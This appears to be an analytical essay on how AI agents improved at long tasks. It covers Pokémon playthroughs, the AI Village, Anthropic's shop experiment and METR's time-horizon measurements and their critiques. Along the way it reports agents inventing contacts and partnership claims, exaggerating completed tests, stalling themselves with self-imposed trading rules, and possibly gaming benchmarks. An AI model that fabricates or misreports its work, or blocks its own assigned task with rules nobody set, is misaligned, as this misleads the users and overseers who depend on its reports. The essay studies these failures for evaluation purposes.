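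OSWorld took longer to reach its limit. AIgazine's *The Race to Human-Level Computer Use* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 61% in October 2025, and VibeCodeHQ, a website about programming with AI, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5% and GPT-5.4 at 75.0% in early 2026. If these second-hand figures are right, computer-use agents went from about 15% to the human score in roughly 16 months, but that score came from students using unfamiliar programs on short tasks. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *OSWorld* also suggested that if agents can do some of the tasks with a script instead of the screen, their skill with mouse and keyboard may be further behind people's than the scores indicate.

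## Pokémon playthroughs, the AI Village and other long public runs

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so even a perfect score on that test wouldn't show that an agent can work for a week. Several groups have tested this by giving agents a long job and letting the public watch or read about it. Agents have tried to finish a Pokémon game, raise money for charity and run a vending machine in an office. These runs reveal problems that short tests tend to miss, such as an agent losing track of its goal or acting for days on something false. But most of them happened only once, under conditions that kept changing, so it is hard to judge from them how fast agents improved.

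### What the Pokémon players could see

In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude tried to finish Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. The player explores a map, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges and finally beats a series of strong opponents called the Elite Four. A person needs roughly 25 hours to finish the game.

The scaffold, built by David Hershey of Anthropic, sent Claude a screenshot at each step. It added facts from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates, and marked the squares where the character could walk. Claude then chose buttons to press or used a navigation tool to reach a location. A full game produces far more text than fits in a context window, so Claude kept notes in files, and a second copy of the model critiqued its play and notes. Even with this help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble following the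 game. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* points out that the model received nothing between screenshots, so it had to work out its position again after every move.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to win three badges. Another public attempt had still won only three after more than 200,000.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in May 2025. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, ran the attempt. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* notes that he gave the model a lot of technical support. His scaffold included a map with detailed labels, data on which squares were passable, and helper agents prompted to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. Google devoted nearly the whole appendix of its Gemini 2.5 report to the playthrough.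 Breunig's *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) recommends the playthrough as a case study in how messy it is to build agents.

Gemini's first complete run took 816 hours and about 106,500 actions. Its second took 406 hours and 36,801 actions, but Zhang had changed both the version of Gemini and the scaffold, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The model still recovered badly from setbacks. In the second run it needed seven attempts to beat the final opponents, and after some defeats it spent hours solving the last cave again when it could have flown past it. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* reports that the model's choices got worse when its team was weak, which Google DeepMind compared to panic.

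OpenAI's GPT-5 also finished a Pokémon game in 2025, in 6,470 steps. Gemini's second run took almost six times as many, but step counts aren't a reliable measure of efficiency because a step can cover different amounts of play. Crossing the same twenty squares of open ground takes twenty steps at one button press per step, four steps at five presses per step, and can take only one with a navigation tool.

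Hours are no better as a measure, because they depend on how fast the model runs. The scaffold also changes the task. With a map that fills in as the character explores, the model has much less to remember, and with a helper for boulder puzzles, it has somewhat less to reason through. A quick finish may therefore be due as much to the engineer's work as to the model's ability.

### Fifteen months in Pokémon Red

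*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that Claude's stream was the best test of progress in the models themselves, because rival projects gave their models much more help. The comparison between projects is fair, but Claude's scaffold changed too. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a forum account of the later attempts, describes those changes and where each model got stuck.

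Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., a multi-story office building, and then more than 50,000 to get through it. To continue, it had to find a key lying on the floor. The scaffold put a small text label on the key, but Opus 4.5 usually overlooked it or dismissed it as an irrelevant character, and searched the same floors for weeks. On one visit it picked up the key for no apparent reason. A mansion whose switches open and close barriers then took another 112,000 steps, during which the model kept recording wrong conclusions in its notes.

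Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the cave before the final opponents, in about 30,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for Opus 4.5. That is a large improvement even if scaffold changes account for some of it. Opus 4.6 then stayed in the cave for months. The player has to push boulders onto switches there, and according to the forum account, the model couldn't see them.

A reader who had watched the stream disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking square and considered that it might be a switch, but then dismissed it as decoration. According to the reader, the model had at one point written down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. This account is more specific and seems more convincing to me. It also matters for the pace of agents, because better vision would not stop a model from deleting a note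 it needs.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, fifteen months after the stream began. It could see the switches, and it noticed failed approaches sooner than Opus 4.5 did. It also had tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, though according to the forum account, these probably didn't decide the outcome. It no longer had the critic. It could also queue more button presses in one step, and one reader suspected that it would look slower than Opus 4.6 if someone counted presses rather than steps. Nobody has run the older models in the newer scaffold, so there is no way to check. Opus 4.7 also had some luck, because it had thrown away an item that earlier models used to escape from caves, which undid their progress.

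The account attributes the win to accumulated small steps, not a great leap in intelligence. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected the win sooner, according to a reader who took part. Gemini had also finished the game around March 2026 with a scaffold roughly as thin as Claude's, although it could write its own route-finding programs.

### From screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake, using only screenshots, with no map, navigation tool or data from the game's memory. Anthropic did not publish the number of steps, the cost or how many attempts the model needed.

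The next month, the blogger qingze tested the claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. At each step, the scaffold sent Fable 5 one screenshot and its own notes, and let it press buttons or rewrite the notes. Fable 5 won the first badge in a Chinese translation of the game in 1,785 steps, which cost $65.40. In an earlier test that gave models only raw screenshots, the best model had completed less than 1% of another Pokémon game. The replication supports Anthropic's claim about vision, but it stopped long before the puzzles that held up Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

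qingze thought that finishing was now a matter of budget and estimated tens of thousands of steps. The post's own figures, 19 minutes of game time for 2,000 steps and $73.50, imply about 158,000 steps and $5,800 for a 25-hour game. Either way, extrapolating from the easiest part of the game is risky.

The logs also showed that Fable 5 remembered the game's story. Just after choosing its first creature, it wrote that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a fight, before either had happened on screen. Its instructions had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Earlier models had the same advantage. Gemini remembered where an exit was, which got its first run past a point that had stopped Claude. Recall also misled Opus 4.7, which walked past a Pokémon Center, where injured creatures recover, because the centres in later games have red roofs and this one was blue.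 The models seem to remember the plot much better than the solutions to individual puzzles, so these runs still test some planning, but less than they would in an unfamiliar game.

### The AI Village

The website AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025. It gives each agent a computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat, then sets an open-ended goal. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December, spending 20 to 80 hours on each goal. The agents ran for two hours every weekday at first, and AI Digest had raised this to eight hours by the summer of 2026. The scaffold isn't specialised for any goal, so an agent usually has to find the right buttons on the screen to send an email.

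The results below come from Tekofsky's reports and from AI Digest, whose summaries a model wrote and which may contain mistakes.

| Goal | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for a charity | April to May 2025 | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | May to June 2025 | 23 people came to a park in San Francisco |
| Run the most profitable merchandise shop | June to July 2025 | The winner, Claude Opus 4, made $126 |
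| Run an experiment on human subjects | September 2025 | 39 of the 126 participants needed, and no control condition |
| Reduce global poverty | October 2025 | A website for checking eligibility for benefits; no replies from more than 50 charities |
| Write a Substack newsletter | Late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one |
| Raise money for a charity again | April 2026 | $510 |

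The totals from the two charity drives are poor measures of the agents' ability. The second drive used much newer models, which made several websites and a promotional video, yet it raised about a quarter as much. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to the audience. In 2025 people could join the agents' chat and help, and viewers gave most of the money. In 2026 the chat was closed to them, fewer people followed the project, and the agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents. She concludes that the newer models were obviously not worse at fundraising. By the same reasoning, the $1,984 raised in 2025 is not strong evidence that the older models were good at it.

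The failures are more informative. While planning the story event, OpenAI's o3 said it had a list of 93 contacts. The list didn't exist, but the other agents accepted the claim and the group lost more than eight hours. o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated it as real. It also repeatedly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and AI Digest eventually removed it.

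During the shop contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these misclicks in its memory as software bugs, which may have led it to interpret later ones the same way. It eventually published a plea for help as a "trapped AI". In another week, agents documented dozens of supposed bugs, 48% of which could not be reproduced.

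Claude models did best on most goals but exaggerated their results. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. While working on poverty and a web game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or how many people used the game. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses did not exist.

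Tekofsky found the models of late 2025 substantially better. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning goals, and Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks that had led its predecessor to give up. In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8. This is one of the better comparisons from the Village because both models had the same goal, tools and hours. But the Village ran only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, and a copy that had spent months in different circumstances might have behaved differently.

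### A shop in an office, and a simulated one

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop was a real business, and it lost money. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that Claudius was instructed to make a profit from products it could buy from wholesalers, and that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the company's chat system.

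Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but lost money over time. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and when employees corrected it, it sent several emails to the company's security staff. It returned to normal after noticing that it was 1 April and inventing a meeting that explained the episode. Anthropic could not say what had caused this or why it ended. The company concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", though it blamed most of the mistakes on missing tools and on training that had made the model comply too readily with requests.

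Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, had software for tracking customers, and also operated machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The Decoder adds that people could still manipulate Claudius and that it still made legal errors. The changes together improved profits, but Anthropic kept altering both the models and the set-up, so it is unclear which changes were responsible. Claudius's remaining openness to manipulation is a serious problem for delegation, since a shopkeeper deals every day with customers who want a bargain.

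Andon Labs also tested agents in a simulated shop, which allows repeated trials. In Vending-Bench, published in February 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while the simulation supplies the wholesalers and the sales. Each decision is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, yet every model had some runs that collapsed. Typically an agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then became caught up in an irrelevant dispute and rarely went back to running the shop. The collapses did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of memory does not fully explain them.

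Runs of the same model differ widely, so a single run in any of the public experiments can prove that a failure is possible but gives almost no idea of how common it is. If Anthropic had opened ten shops with identical copies of Claudius, some might have made money in the first phase.

### What changed by 2026

Some of the problems that early users had with Auto-GPT became much less common. GPT-4.1 kept repeating itself in the Village in 2025, while Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.4 did not. Note-taking also improved. qingze cites an account by Anthropic in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after 14,000 steps of Pokémon, had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files and three badges.

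Agents still lost sight of their goals, but more slowly. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes four months in the Village when that model's goal was to make as much play money as possible on the prediction market Manifold. The model wrote itself elaborate rules for checking trades, which prevented nearly all trading for weeks. When one of the organisers asked about its inactivity, it agreed that the process was too elaborate, but it changed course only after another agent passed on a human observer's criticism. It then made about sixteen trades in a day. It ended with a trading profit of roughly 1,515 units.

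AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* describes a similar case, in which the model was supposed to maximise a merchandise shop's profit from July to November 2026. It made about fifty products, wrote some eighty fables to go with them, and earned around $360 from about 20 orders. In August it acknowledged that it had been "optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion", but sales remained rare. Opus 4 had won the 2025 contest with 24 orders in under three weeks, although the audiences were too different for a fair comparison. A model wrote both of these profiles, so their interpretations need some caution. The pattern is still plausible, and an owner would struggle to notice it because an agent working diligently on the wrong thing looks busy.

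Agents also continued to acquire false beliefs through their memory. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network were mostly talking to themselves, and it sensibly marked some threads to avoid. When it later compressed its notes, it changed the reason to a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". In one of qingze's trial runs, a small model noted that "All movement directions fail" and relied on that note over the screen for more than 1,800 further steps.

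Other agents can sometimes correct such errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, still running in the Village in mid-2026, had begun attributing its difficulties to a hostile intelligence inside the computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the newer agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. It went back to its assigned goals but was no better at them, because it still clicked in the wrong places.

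## Measuring the length of tasks agents can complete, 2019 to November 2026

Claudius's shop, Gemini's Pokémon game and the AI Village's charity drives have no common scale, because the agents did different jobs and received different help. METR, the evaluation group that began as ARC Evals, provides a common scale by measuring tasks in human working time. It times skilled people on a large number of separate tasks, then calculates the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to one half. METR's chart of these time horizons has become the usual evidence that agents are improving exponentially. The chart is strong evidence of this for software tasks, but a much poorer guide to what agents can do on a particular date.

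### Timing people, then running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest are single steps in a programmer's work, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about three seconds. One nine-minute task is to find a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples. One eight-hour task is to make software for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

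METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and timed them attempting the tasks. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person took 30 minutes and another took two hours, the geometric mean would be √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

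Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every run as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that a constant chance of failure per minute of work could explain this, but METR's method doesn't depend on any explanation. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

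*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and *β* to match the recorded results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a *β* of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. An eight-hour task is one doubling below the horizon, so the agent's chance of completing it is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. Its chance is 77% on a four-hour task and 35% on a 32-hour task. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 16 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 3.2 hours.

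The same curve would put this agent's 99% horizon at just under five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It does publish 80% horizons, which in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207.

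A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in a fraction of that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. Similarly, Gemini's 816 hours of playing Pokémon do not imply a horizon of any particular length.

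A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault, and you can only understand the next step if you know what has already failed.

An agent with a 50% success rate may always complete the same half of its tasks, or it may have an even chance on each. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results like these would score at least two thirds on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

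### From seconds to hours

GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reached about half a minute. The table starts with GPT-4, the model Auto-GPT first used.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
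| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for METR's tasks to measure |

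An earlier section set the third threshold for arrival at completing tasks of several hours at least half the time. By these figures, agents reached it with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, between 32 and 36 months after ChatGPT's release. The exact number of hours meant by "several" makes little difference, because the two models came out less than four months apart.

Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by two models. Of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 consisted of repeating an action that had already failed, a habit that had exasperated Auto-GPT users. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1 were of this kind. Better models had largely stopped repeating failed actions, without a new kind of scaffold to prevent it. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, against 8 for GPT-4, but this doesn't show that it had become more inclined to quit, because it completed more of the easy tasks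 and so its failures came on harder ones.

The 2025 paper fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR published revised estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, in which the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

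In a year, a one-hour horizon grows to 3.4 hours if it doubles every 207 days, to about 7 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and to about 17 hours if it doubles every 89 days. The models of 2025 and early 2026 would have surprised a reader of the 2025 paper who expected the long-run rate to continue.

The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three. It depends on a small number of models, METR gives no confidence interval for it, and the doubling time over the same period was 109 days on the original tasks. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers them an improvement. Even so, about 20 days of the difference between the old trend and the new one came from changing the test.

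A simpler check uses only the first and last models in the table. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in a little under three years, or one about every four and a half months. That is clearly faster than the original estimate of one every seven months, whatever the best figure for the period since 2024 may be.

### Where the tasks ran out

In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 12 hours on 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Too strong a penalty would flatten the curve. For an agent that succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which would explain why the first estimate was too high. The doubling times from January predate the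 correction, so they may be slightly too short.

The mistake changed the result for Opus 4.6 by about a sixth, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. Paying several people to spend days on each of dozens of tasks is slow and expensive, and some of those people will fail.

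Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the shortage matters because METR needs both tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't to find the length at which the agent's success rate falls to half. Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little data for setting the upper end of its estimate. The resulting interval of 5 to 66 hours covers nearly four doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the 89-day rate. METR called the estimate "extremely noisy", and David Rein of METR insisted that the group meant it. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

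In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some commentary was imprecise about what this meant. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from a newsletter on technology and growth, reported that Mythos had completed some tasks that would take a person roughly 16 hours, which is much easier than reaching a 16-hour horizon. In the 2025 paper, o3 completed several tasks of more than four hours, though its horizon was under two hours.

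### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

Many criticisms of the chart concern the human times. If every recorded time were double what it should be, every horizon would be doubled too, but the ratios between models' horizons would stay the same, so the doubling time would not change. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones is worse, because it makes the trend too steep or too shallow.

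*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, tested this by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. It allowed for tasks with few attempts, estimated times and failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

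On the two sets of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR discarded the rest. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task would take that person more than ten hours, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it was. In METR (2026), an account of the method's limitations, the group replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but agrees that counting the failures would make the measured lengths longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. Discarding the failures therefore understates the agents' horizons, whereas critics who object to the small human sample usually suspect that the chart overstates them.

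ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to its more skilled people, because METR has not published the necessary data. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times for the harder tasks would be too short. Recent models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

A related error does appear in Kwa and colleagues' comparison with SWE-bench Verified. They applied the same method to published scores on that test and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times were engineers' estimates of how long a repair would take someone already familiar with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too low mainly for the easiest repairs, which makes weaker models look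 worse than they were and exaggerates the growth since.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption, estimating the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to managing half-hour ones, but it must improve far more to get from half an hour to five hours, even though both steps are a factor of ten on METR's chart.

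The best models passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2024, when o1 reached about 40 minutes. Part of the growth since 2024 was therefore unusually easy, and a doubling time measured from that year could make progress look too fast.

However, growth after the flat stretch was just as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than a year later, which is a doubling about every 97 days. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 were five hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time would be about 149 days. Both are well under the original 207 days. Nguyen and Fithian themselves don't dispute that the growth is exponential. Neither their model nor METR's uses release dates, so the growth can't have been built into either one.

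They also tested whether METR should fit a separate steepness *β* to each model, as it does, or a single value for all models. The single value better predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting, by 11 of 12 measures. This makes some of METR's 80% horizons look doubtful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in late 2025 that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents had become able to do longer tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. That could not happen with a single *β*, because a longer 50% horizon would always mean a longer 80% horizon. The ratio of nearly eleven to one between Opus 4.5's two horizons may largely result from fitting two parameters to too few tasks.

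Developers could also distort the trend by training on similar tasks. Goel (2025), in *how to game the metr plot*, pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topic of each was public. A company could prepare a model for those topics, perhaps without meaning to, and a few extra successes would greatly lengthen the model's measured time horizon. Goel offered this as a reason not to infer too much from the chart, but praised the idea behind it. METR later more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more. Its reviewers also check for runs in which an agent cheats the marking program, but those checks wouldn't catch a model that had trained on similar tasks.

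### Tidy tasks and untidy work

More long tasks would not answer Lee's other objection, which is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can mark, while much paid work is not like that. In such work, people depend on colleagues, discover halfway through that the goal has changed, and disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR accepts nearly all of this. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, or that people can delegate every task shorter than eight hours, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

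To measure how much the tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works and whether a mistake uses up something scarce. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. However, a program marked even the messiest tasks, so the result is weak evidence about work that no program can mark. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

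Another comparison used repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

For an employer with experienced staff, the dates are considerably later. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a job at the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 would take someone who knew the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 5 to 18 means a delay of about 10 to 18 months. Measured against maintainers, the threshold of several hours that GPT-5 reached in August 2025 would move to between mid-2026 and early 2027. METR took the ratio from a small set of repairs, so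 these dates are rough, but the choice of whom to time clearly matters more than most of the statistical disputes.

METR has also compared time horizons in domains beyond software, and reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An agent might therefore complete a day's programming but fail at a task that takes a person a few minutes with a mouse, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the Village. If horizons double at about the same rate in every domain, a domain whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is between six and seven doublings behind, which is more than two years at 131 days per doubling.

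The writer Ramez Naam thinks the chart also misjudges the growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's figures suggest, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours was only 46% in October.

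### The tests of November 2026

METR changed its tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present results that bear on whether AI could speed up AI research. The second half of their title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

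The open-ended tasks address a weakness in METR's testing that longer software tasks would not. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as with the calendar repair described earlier, and METR had been testing agents on that kind of task. If companies also train their models on such tasks, the chart could rise quickly while agents get only slightly better at everything else.

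In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the agent reliability research discussed earlier, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

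Models did make some progress on evaluation design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can clear that bar and still be of no use to the staff. Improvement between these verbal grades can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. The grades also depend on the judgment of a few people at one organisation, and a program can't produce them overnight for the next model. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

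## Why longer tasks fail more often

METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, but few people would leave an agent unsupervised at that failure rate. They might require a success rate of 80% or 99%, which the agent can reach only on shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a task. If it builds up in a simple way, we can calculate the reliability lag from the 50% horizon and its doubling time.

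### Multiplying small risks

Barak and Edelman multiplied small risks to argue that long tasks are hard to learn, and the same calculation applies to completing them. If an agent gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time.

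Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic against language models in a March 2023 debate, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model feeds each token it writes back into its input, so every token is a step. If each token has a chance *e* of introducing an error that later tokens can't correct, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as the answer gets longer.

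If *e* were 1%, a 500-token answer would be right 0.7% of the time. ChatGPT was already writing good answers of that length, so either its error rate was far lower or most of its errors did no lasting harm. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two assumptions behind this kind of calculation: that the chance of error is the same at every step, and that the model never corrects itself. The second is especially doubtful for a coding agent, which can run its program, see the error and go back to fix it.

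### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord measures tasks in human minutes instead of steps, which avoids having to decide what counts as a step. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, where a minute means the amount a person would do in that time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (½)^(*t*/*h*)

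where *h* is the 50% horizon. Ord calls *h* a half-life, because radioactive atoms decay by the same rule. The formula also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has an even chance of getting through Monday, it has only a one-in-four chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to *p* and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any other success rate: *t*/*h* = ln *p* / ln 0.5. For 80% this is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. (As a check, an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks will complete three in a row 51% of the time.) For 99% it is 0.01005/0.693, or about one seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that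 take just under four hours and 99% of tasks that take ten minutes.

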